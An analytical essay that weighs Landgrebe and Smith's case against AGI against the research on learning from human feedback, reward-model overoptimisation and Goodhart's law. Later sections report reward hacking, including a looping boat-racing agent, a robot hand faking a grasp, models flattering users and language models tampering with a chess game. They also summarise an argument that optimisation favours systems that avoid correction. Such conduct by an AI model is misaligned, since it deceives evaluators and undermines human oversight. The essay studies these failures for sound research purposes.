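A simple example shows that a learner can cope with a non-ergodic process. One coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. Someone picks one at random, without saying which, and flips it repeatedly. Averaged over all possible runs, half the flips are heads. But in any one long run, the share of heads approaches either 0.3 or 0.7, so the process is non-ergodic.

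Suppose a learner sees 14 heads in the first 20 flips. Each head favours the 0.7 coin by 7 to 3, and each tail favours the other coin by the same ratio. Six of the heads cancel the six tails, and the remaining eight put the odds that this is the 0.7 coin at (7/3)⁸, or about 880 to 1. The learner should put the probability of heads on the next flip at 0.6995, almost exactly the 0.7 that someone who knew the coin would give.

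Nothing in this example changes over time. The formal definitions that Landgrebe and Smith start from also concern systems with constant probabilities, which can be ergodic or non-ergodic. Their gamble is no harder to learn than the coin. A player's fortune is non-ergodic, but anyone who watches 1,000 rounds will see that there are two factors, each occurring about half the time. They warn, though, that the gamble is too simple to stand for real complex systems. Ergodicity isn't enough for prediction either, since flips of a fair coin are ergodic and nobody can predict the next one.

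Non-ergodicity can still mislead a learner who has seen only one run. Someone who has studied 10,000 flips of the 0.3 coin will be badly wrong about the next coin if it is the other one. The learner can avoid this error by studying many runs and then looking at a few flips of the new coin. Similarly, developers train a chatbot on text by a vast number of people, and in use the chatbot also receives what the current customer has written so far.

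The argument therefore needs a stronger premise than non-ergodicity, namely unpredictable distribution shift. Human behaviour would have to change in ways that neither old data nor recent observations reveal, and quickly enough to spoil the system's answers. Only observation can settle whether this happens, and the answer probably differs between tasks. Complaints about cracked kettles are unlikely to change much from one year to the next, but fraudsters change their methods because a company has learned to detect the old ones. The October 2026 paper does not measure how fast any human activity changes.

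### Learning without a fixed distribution

Some guarantees hold even when the distribution changes without any pattern. They come from *online learning*, in which a learner makes predictions one at a time and finds out the right answer after each one.

The learner starts with N fixed predictors and gives them all equal weight. In each round, every predictor makes a forecast, and the learner's forecast is the weighted average of these. The learner then sees the right answer and gives each predictor a loss between 0, for a perfect forecast, and 1, for the worst possible one. It multiplies each predictor's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number, so that predictors that do badly lose influence.

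The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the single predictor that turns out to be best. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi prove that, for common measures of loss and a suitable η, the regret after T rounds is at most √((T/2) × ln N). With 100 predictors and 10,000 rounds, the bound is √(5,000 × 4.605) ≈ 152, or about 0.015 per round. The bound requires no ergodicity or probabilities, and it holds for every sequence of right answers, including one that an opponent chooses to defeat the learner.

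But the guarantee only limits how much worse the learner can do than the best of its 100 predictors. If the best has an average loss of 0.05, the learner's is at most about 0.065. If the best has an average loss of 0.5, the learner's may be 0.515, which is worse than the 0.5 anyone can achieve on yes-or-no questions by always answering "50%". So if customers start to write about a kind of fault that none of the kitchen company's predictors can recognise, the theorem gives the company no useful guarantee.

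A single best predictor is also a poor standard of comparison when the world keeps changing, because one predictor may be best in spring and another after Christmas. The learner can allow for this by treating each possible schedule of switches between predictors as a predictor. There are about 10⁵⁵ schedules with up to ten switches in 10,000 rounds, and the same formula then limits the regret to about 0.08 per round. With up to 1,000 switches, the limit is about 0.63 per round, which is a weaker guarantee than the learner would get by answering "50%" every time. The guarantee on the learner's performance therefore depends on how often the target changes, as well as on how good the predictors are.

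The learner also needs to find out the right answer after each round. An assistant that writes to customers rarely finds out unless a manager checks its replies.

### Copying one person or producing another

Many of the objections to Landgrebe and Smith concern what an AGI would have to do. Simon distinguishes two things "emulating" a system could mean. One is to copy a particular system, such as a hurricane now at sea, closely enough to predict when and where it will reach land. The other is to produce a new example of the same kind, such as a simulated hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. The second can be possible when the first is not. Similarly, an AGI would have to be another system with human-level intelligence, but not a copy of any particular person.

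The kitchen company needs a reply that the managers would accept, and many different replies would do. It doesn't need to predict what a particular manager would write. Even if human behaviour is too complex to predict in detail, the company may still be able to get an acceptable reply.

The October 2026 paper unintentionally supports Simon on this point. Landgrebe and Smith write that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. But a person's brain also follows only one such path, and people can't predict an open environment either. An exact simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the person it copied.

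Simon's other main objection is to the argument, which he attributes to Landgrebe and Smith, that people cope with complex systems such as the weather and the stock market, but a machine could cope only if it had accurate models of them, which it cannot have. Simon doubts that people do cope with hurricanes or market crashes. To the extent that they manage hurricanes, they rely on imperfect computer models. So either imperfect models are enough for coping, or people don't cope.

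Landgrebe and Smith have replied to a later version of this objection. They agree that the argument as Simon states it is flawed, but deny that it is theirs. They claim that people evolved to handle constantly changing situations, such as looking after young children in a playground or answering a heckler, and that the brain does not do this by computing. Even if that is true, a machine might still do these things about as well by a different method.

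The weather is a standard example of a complex system, so it is a good test of how much a partial model can achieve. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say that machines can at best partially emulate the human mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. Yet forecasts are useful, and they have improved steadily for decades. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network called GraphCast on 39 years of weather records. It forecast the weather up to ten days ahead more accurately than the leading conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Chaos still limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, but GraphCast learned a useful approximation of a complex system from past data.

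Simon also cites NASA's recent asteroid missions as evidence that people find good approximations when they want them enough. This is weaker evidence, because the movements of planets and spacecraft are among the few natural processes that Landgrebe and Smith accept as close to a logic system.

Simon also suggests that computers can host complex systems. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, produces intricate and surprising patterns, and the training of a neural network can be non-ergodic and close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a logic system may produce output like that of a complex system without being a complex system. But only the output matters for approximation. A network that gives replies the managers would accept has come close to the target, whether or not it works as a brain does.

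In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) observes that the book moves between claiming that mathematicians have no known method for modelling complex systems and claiming that there can't be one. William Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. The book's evidence supports only the first claim. A proof by contradiction shows that the halting problem can't be solved, but Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing comparable for modelling complex systems. They allow that mathematicians will discover new types of models, but say that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution that would be required, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that two great physicists' opinions don't prove that nobody will ever succeed.

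Rapaport also objects that the book sets the standard too high. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can give. Human drivers provide no such proof, and Rapaport would instead compare the numbers of serious accidents. He adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful, because someone who took account of every detail of the world could never act.

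In their published answer, Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ask for perfection. They claim that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, including that of a parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. They say that mathematics describes regularities, and that the behaviour of non-ergodic, driven systems is irregular. They regard this limit as part of human nature, because people's mathematical abilities probably have a biological basis.

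This answer deals with the charge of perfectionism better than with the missing proof. If the obstacle is what people can work out, it matters that nobody has to work out the equations of a neural network. Landgrebe and Smith themselves observed in 2019 that optimisation can create models that people could not construct. In the October 2026 paper, they say they don't believe such methods will succeed with complex systems as a whole either, again because of non-ergodicity.

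Rapaport thinks that language models only appear to understand, and that an AGI would have to combine them with programs that reason by explicit rules. His objection shows that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved their conclusion, but it gives no reason to expect that training on examples alone will be enough.

### How the predictions have fared

An argument about what machines will never do implies predictions. In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith wrote that most people who talk to a machine would quickly sense that something was wrong, which was a fair description at the time. They criticised XiaoIce, a popular Microsoft chatbot, and similar systems for giving bland answers and becoming less coherent as a conversation went on. They also reported that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, answered only 4.1% of the questions in one test correctly.

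Six years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested newer models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each participant exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

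The result refutes the claim that most people will quickly notice, at least for short typed chats. It doesn't refute the full claim about conversation, because Landgrebe and Smith meant open-ended conversation, including tone of voice and gestures, in which the human never has to make allowances for the machine. They had also rejected Turing's version of the test as a criterion for AGI. Five minutes gives little chance to check whether a system stays coherent, and the 36% figure shows how much the result depended on the role the model was playing.

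They were much more optimistic about machines on narrow tasks. They expected dialogue systems to handle a double-digit percentage of customer requests in the medium term, because customers can be persuaded to speak clearly and keep to a set range of sentences if that gets them a quick answer. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries is well within what they consider possible.

Landgrebe and Smith predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying to obtain a high score, could not produce convincing dialogue. They argued that nothing in a conversation corresponds to winning a game, so a machine can't score the moves automatically. This prediction was less successful, because developers have since used reward models to supply the scores. These models give the training a definite objective, although it is a proxy for a good conversation.

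As the systems improved, Landgrebe and Smith based more of their argument on novelty. In 2023, they called applications of language models "very impressive" and said that the output can be very convincing when a question resembles the training data. On subjects that the data hardly cover, they said, the output includes made-up things, such as journal articles and entire Swiss valleys. In October 2026, they attributed much of the models' success in tests to overlap between the test questions and the training data, citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledged that faulty tests don't prove their thesis.

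They also predict that if researchers build tests from constantly renewed material that developers have not seen, the results will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any customer's letter of more than a few sentences is a sequence that nobody has written before, and chatbots answer such letters all the time. The prediction must therefore be about material that is new in kind.

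They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) as evidence that the failure is already visible. In it, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave language models puzzles of increasing size, and the models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. One model could make the 31 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but it failed on an 11-move puzzle about ferrying people across a river. The researchers suggested that such river puzzles are rare on the web, which fits the prediction. But the models also failed on towers with more discs, although many textbooks explain how to solve them, so unfamiliarity can't explain all the failures. Critics soon pointed out that some of the larger river puzzles had no solution.

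ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a more direct test of novelty. Players get no instructions and have to work out the controls and the aim from the screen. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, not just on the share of games it solves. The foundation doesn't publish the games it uses for its verified scores.

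*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50% when the games appeared in March 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, the foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every developer. The score was 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

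These scores count against the prediction but don't settle the matter. In March, someone could have cited the games as strong evidence for it, and six months later a model was doing well on them. The paper that makes the prediction came out after the September results but doesn't discuss them. However, developers could study the public example games and train their models on similar ones, so the hidden games may have been less new to the models in September than in March. Landgrebe and Smith would also require the games to be renewed continually, which the foundation doesn't do.

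Each of these games also has an explicit success condition, which the player has to discover. The program running the game can check at any moment whether she has won, whereas no program can check whether the reply about the cracked kettle was good. A high score is therefore evidence that a system can deal with an unfamiliar task, but it doesn't show whether the system can approximate a target that nobody can specify.

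## Theorems and experiments on optimising an approximate objective

In some experiments, researchers have trained systems without a written success condition, using only people's judgements of the systems' attempts. This works better than a sceptic might expect, until the system optimises too hard for favourable judgements.

### Learning from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They did not know how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but a person can easily tell which of two attempts looks more like one, so they trained the robot from such choices.

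Two networks learn at the same time. One controls the robot, and the other is a reward model that scores each moment of its movement. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The score of a clip is the sum of the scores of its moments. If two clips score R₁ and R₂, the basic version of the method predicts that she will prefer the first with probability

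e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to fit her choices, while the other network learns movements that score highly. New clips come from the robot's latest attempts, so she keeps correcting the reward model on the robot's current movements.

After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and do another. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg.

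No formula measures how good a backflip is, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" could only present videos for that task. To get numbers, the researchers also trained systems on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that have formulas for success, which they hid from the systems. With 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched robots trained directly on the formulas, although each result from human feedback comes from a single run. The games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. A few systems matched or beat those trained on the game's own score, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

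*Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported teaching a robot a harder movement, a double backflip, with fewer comparisons (300). Its reward model takes earlier movements into account, because one can't tell from a single moment how many times the robot has turned. The robot did not learn the double backflip when the reward model lacked this memory.

Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). People compared summaries of Reddit posts, and a language model learned to write summaries that a reward model scored highly. In 61% of comparisons, judges preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those that Reddit users had written for their own posts. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. OpenAI then trained a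 general assistant, InstructGPT, in the same way, and most chatbots since have had some training of this kind.

The reward models in the summary experiment were fairly accurate. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven of them, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. On one test, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters predicted people's choices almost as often as two people agreed (66.9% of the time). But when the researchers optimised an earlier reward model increasingly strongly, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually, people tended to dislike the summaries it scored most highly.

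Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the target from the early clips.

### Why a small average error is not enough

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like those that people compared, and optimisation leads the system away from them. A low average error on the compared outputs therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will choose good outputs.

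Suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 999 of them to within 0.01 and overrates one worthless action by 10. Its average error is at most (999 × 0.01 + 10)/1,000, or about 0.02, which would look excellent in a test. But an optimiser, meaning any procedure that looks for the highest score, picks the worthless action every time and so does worse than a system that chooses at random.

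A limit on the worst-case error would prevent this. If every score is within ε of the true value, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because its score is at most ε too high and the best action's score is at most ε too low. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network this accurate exists, but training on examples usually controls only the average error.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues study when a low average error in a reward model guarantees low *regret*, meaning that the system does almost as well as the best possible one. They consider problems with finitely many situations and actions. If every case has some probability of appearing in the data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model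 can achieve that error and an optimiser that follows it still does very badly. This can happen when some bad behaviour is so rare in the data that a large error there hardly affects the average. For some starting systems, it can happen even if training penalises large departures from the system's original behaviour.

In the example, an average error of 0.00001 would be low enough, because the errors on all 1,000 actions would then add up to 0.01. There are far too many possible written replies for any developer to reach the corresponding accuracy on them. However, Fluri and colleagues prove only that a harmful reward model with a low average error exists. Whether training produces one depends on the network and the data.

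*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which standard training fails. In the kitchen company's version, the assistant has four possible replies to a customer who is not entitled to a refund.

| Reply | Promises a refund | Apologises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
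| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

The company collects thousands of comparisons of A with B, but only one of B with C. Managers make mistakes, and the formula for comparisons gives a 27% chance that the manager prefers B to C that one time. If so, the reward model scores promising a refund as good, because no other comparison tests this, and the optimiser chooses A or B. Averaged over all outcomes, the loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons of A with B the company collects.

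The paper also proves that a more cautious method succeeds. This method subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score. The allowance is large for the refund, whose score is based on a single comparison, and small for the apology, so the method chooses D.

Small errors can also add up when a system acts over many steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that reward a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Suppose the true reward is 100 for reaching the goal, 0 for each of the 1,000 steps that follow, and −1 for each step of preparation. A system that pursues the goal averages about 0.1 per step. If the proxy instead gives 5 for each step of preparation, the optimal system under the proxy prepares forever, and its true reward is −1 per step.

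Imperfect scores do no harm if they still rank the best action first. If the best reply is worth 0.3 more than any other, errors of up to 0.1 can't change the choice. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this idea to prove tighter limits on regret when people's preferences between actions are clear. For the kitchen company, the limits would be tighter for simple questions about deliveries than for disputes in which the managers can hardly decide between two replies.

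### Omitted attributes and extreme errors

A proxy may also leave out something that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute can mean less of another. They give the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

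For example, suppose an assistant divides a fixed amount of effort between friendliness (share a) and accuracy (share b = 1 − a). The value to the customer is ln a + ln b, but the proxy measures only ln a.

| Share for friendliness | Proxy, ln a | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −1.39 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −4.62 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.21 |

Moving from 99% to 99.99% raises the proxy by only about 0.01 but lowers the customer's value by 4.6. That value can fall without limit because ln b does. If the managers' scores run from 0 to 1, the worst outcome is a score of 0, though that could still be a disaster for the customer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they update the proxy as the machine works, or if the objective can refer to every attribute.

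Other theorems concern how errors are distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the value of the target and ξ is the error. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.) They model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose proxy score M exceeds a threshold m, and study how the average of G changes as m rises. The change depends partly on the *tails* of the distributions. A bell curve has light tails, so extreme values are very rare. Losses from natural disasters have a heavy tail, because a few are vastly larger than the rest.

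If G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average of G among outputs that score above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b the variance of ξ and c their covariance, which is positive if overrated outputs tend to be good ones. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, outputs that score just above 10 have an average true value of about 8. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better output. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign", because the target keeps improving even though the correlation between G and M among the remaining outputs shrinks to zero. They assume that a is larger than b. In fact, a + c only has to be positive, which is true whenever the proxy and the target are positively correlated to begin with.

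In their second case, G is never negative and averages 1, while ξ has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where G is smallest. The optimiser therefore finds the outputs with the largest errors, which tend to be the worst outputs. In one version, the average of G among outputs scoring above m is about 1/m², so it falls to 0.01 at m = 10 and 0.0001 at m = 100.

If a heavy-tailed error is independent of G and G has a light tail, strong optimisation is useless but not harmful. The highest scores come from large errors, so the average of G among those outputs returns to what it was without selection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) introduced the distinction between this "weak" form of Goodhart's law and the "strong" form, in which optimisation is harmful.

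The harmful result therefore depends on how the errors relate to the target as well as on their tails. In that example, a lighter tail even makes G fall faster, for instance as 1/m³. All these results describe the limit as m grows without bound, and the proofs cover particular families of distributions. A developer who stops at a moderate score needs an experiment to find out what happens there.

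### A large network in place of the human target

Measuring overoptimisation with people is expensive because it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the target. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

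One method of optimisation was *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n replies and the system returns the one the proxy scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the new behaviour was from the old. The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become, averaged over the replies the system now gives. If a system now gives only replies that used to make up 1% of its output, in the same proportions as before, each has become 100 times more likely and the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

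Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the change in the gold score closely followed the curve d(a − bd), where the constants a and b depend on the proxy. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Replies to choose from (n) | d | Gain in the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
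| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few replies. The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4. The curve is quite flat near the peak, so a developer who stops at 16 or 1,000 replies instead of 147 loses at most a tenth of the possible gain.

The researchers chose the form of the curve from results for up to 1,000 replies, then tested it with 60,000, and it still held. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b ln d), with different constants. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the original behaviour for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

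With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped considerably, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A larger language model started with better replies and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

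The fall in the gold score shows that the proxy is not just the target plus independent bell-shaped noise. With such noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, as in the benign case. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxy learned patterns that hold only for ordinary replies. For example, longer replies may be better in the training data, so the proxy gives longer replies higher scores and the optimised system writes replies that are far too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

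Overoptimisation also occurs in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

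A gold model is a network of the same general design as the proxies, and it gives every reply a fixed score, which a human target may not do. The experiment therefore assumes that a stable target function exists, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. It can show that optimisation causes trouble even when such a function exists, but not how well a network approximates a target that people dispute or keep revising.

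It also can't reveal mistakes that the gold model shares with the people it learned from. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand, trained on human comparisons, that learned to look as if it were holding a ball when it wasn't. The people's choices rewarded this trick, so a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would have rewarded it too.

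### Rubrics and larger reward models

Since 2025, developers have increasingly trained systems for open-ended tasks with *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For the message about the cracked kettle, a rubric might give three points for stating the returns policy correctly, three for addressing the Saturday deadline, three for promising only what the warehouse can deliver and one for politeness. The rubric is in effect a partial specification of the objective in words.

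In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained models on medical and science questions, using rubrics that language models wrote separately for each question. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, this raised scores by up to roughly 30% compared with training in which a judge gave each answer a single overall mark. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, though doctors wrote them. The result is therefore good evidence that systems can learn to meet written criteria, but weaker evidence that their advice to patients would improve in ways the criteria don't mention.

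A model can also game a rubric. Zenan Huang and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) that their model learned to open by praising the user's question and to praise its own answer. They added a rubric that penalised both habits. This is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, because a developer can describe a fault in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons, although someone has to notice the fault first.

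Junkai Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) that errors among the best answers matter most, because these are the answers that optimisation selects. If a reward model fails to distinguish excellent answers from good ones, optimisation soon goes wrong, whereas confusing terrible answers with poor ones does little damage. They had a language model compare pairs of very good answers and turn the differences into new criteria, which substantially reduced overoptimisation.

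The amount of human feedback also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used 1,000 questions that users had asked chatbots on the website Arena. The subjects ranged from programming to everyday topics, so many questions had no answer that a program could check. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 replies.

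The highest gain grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The pattern held for all three sizes of proxy and when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, the data were not enough to distinguish √(ln M) growth from ln M growth.

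Aouad and colleagues also derive the formula from a simple model, in which a system chooses among responses whose true values are independent draws from a bell curve. Whatever method the system uses, its average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of the true values, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so K should grow roughly in line with ln(pM). With best-of-n, a company with ten times as many comparisons can therefore choose from about ten times as many replies.

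### Whether anyone can find the stopping point

Maier and colleagues draw a much more worrying conclusion from the theorems about tails. Nobody can write down the target of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know how the error between the target and the training objective is distributed. The error can grow in any of the many respects that the objective does not specify, which makes heavy tails likely. They consider the harmful form of Goodhart's law a plausible default and conclude that developers cannot tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful.

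They then argue that staying switched on, gaining resources and avoiding correction help systems that act on their own achieve almost any goal, so strong optimisation favours systems that do these things. Past some level of ability, people could permanently lose control of such systems. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the size of the network.

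Experiments provide evidence that systems exploit faulty objectives. In a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, a system went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. When researchers told advanced language models to beat a strong chess program, some tampered with the game to register a win.

They claim that the harmful form can be avoided only if the error has a thinner tail than the target, but the theorems they cite support a weaker conclusion. In the benign case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, both have equally thin tails and the target keeps improving. In the harmful case, the harm also depends on the largest errors falling on the worst outputs. Not knowing which case applies is a good reason for caution, but not for treating the worst case as the most likely.

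Developers can also measure the target without a formula. The kitchen company can show its managers a sample of replies at each stage of training and stop when their approval no longer rises. This *early stopping* finds the turning point during training, which is consistent with the claim that nobody can find it beforehand. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

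Checks of this kind can miss small or rare problems. Suppose approval falls from 80% to 78%. The company needs about 3,300 judgements before the drop and as many after it for the drop to be twice as large as the typical sampling error. Rare disasters are even harder to detect. If managers find no dangerous reply among 1,000, the true rate could easily be 1 in 500, which would mean 2,000 dangerous replies for a company that sends a million. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o after release because the chatbot flattered its users, a fault the company had not caught in its own tests.

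Fresh human judgements can also move the turning point, because they correct the reward model on the replies the system has begun to write. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If developers cover a distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, every round contributes (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), and the total is

d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

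With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 10, one round gives a gain of 4.2, and four rounds give 7.7. This calculation assumes that the constants stay the same across rounds and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption, and the calculation must break down for large k. The failure in Pong is more direct evidence that new comparisons matter. But new comparisons can't help when the people making them are fooled, as they were by the robot hand.

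Reward-model *ensembles* can flag possible errors without human review. Developers train several reward models and distrust any output on which they disagree. If one model scores a worthless action at 10 while two others score it at 0.1 and 0.2, an optimiser that uses the lowest score will value the action at 0.1. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this kind of cautious scoring against a gold model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). It practically eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-n, and did the same for reinforcement learning when combined with a small penalty for distance. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues had less success in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). An optimiser can exploit a mistake that all the models share as easily as it can exploit a single model's mistake, and their reward models often shared mistakes, especially when they had all started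 from the same pretrained network.

In principle, a reward model could allow for its own errors so well that optimising it never does harm on average. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the score of each response is its expected true value given all the comparisons. Whichever response the system chooses, the expected true value equals the expected score, so a higher score can't make the target worse on average. In the example with 1,000 actions, such a reward model would never score an action at 10, because no action is worth more than 1. But this requires correct assumptions about how true values are distributed, and nobody can be sure of those assumptions for written replies. The same problem affects the rule for setting K, which depends on p. A developer can use the rule to work out how the safe distance grows with more data, but not the distance itself.

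The proposed limit on optimisation has this difficulty too, since if nobody can locate the turning point in advance, nobody can be sure that a limit set in advance is safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the proposal some support in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. They also show that restricting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes, but proving that such an amount exists does not enable anyone to calculate it for a real system.

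The kitchen company doesn't need that calculation. It can train a little, ask the managers, and go back to last week's version if the replies have got worse. A bad round leads to some refunds and apologies. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest when a developer can't go back. Checking after each round is useless if a single round can produce a system that prevents its own correction, and the experiments with gold models don't cover that case. Gao and colleagues say that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may no longer hold for systems that can.

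## Whether human judgements supply a single target

In the gold-model experiments, a single network supplies all the scores, so every reply has one true score. The kitchen company's target depends on the judgements of several managers and thousands of customers. Before the company can measure how close its assistant comes to the target, it has to find out how much these people agree and whether each of them would judge the same reply the same way twice.

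### How often raters agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank several answers to the same request. Two contractors put a pair of answers in the same order about 73% of the time, or 77% in a separate group whose rankings OpenAI did not use in training. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which counts only the agreement beyond chance. For the first group, kappa is (0.73 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI picked the contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers in a screening test, so a random sample of the public would probably agree less.

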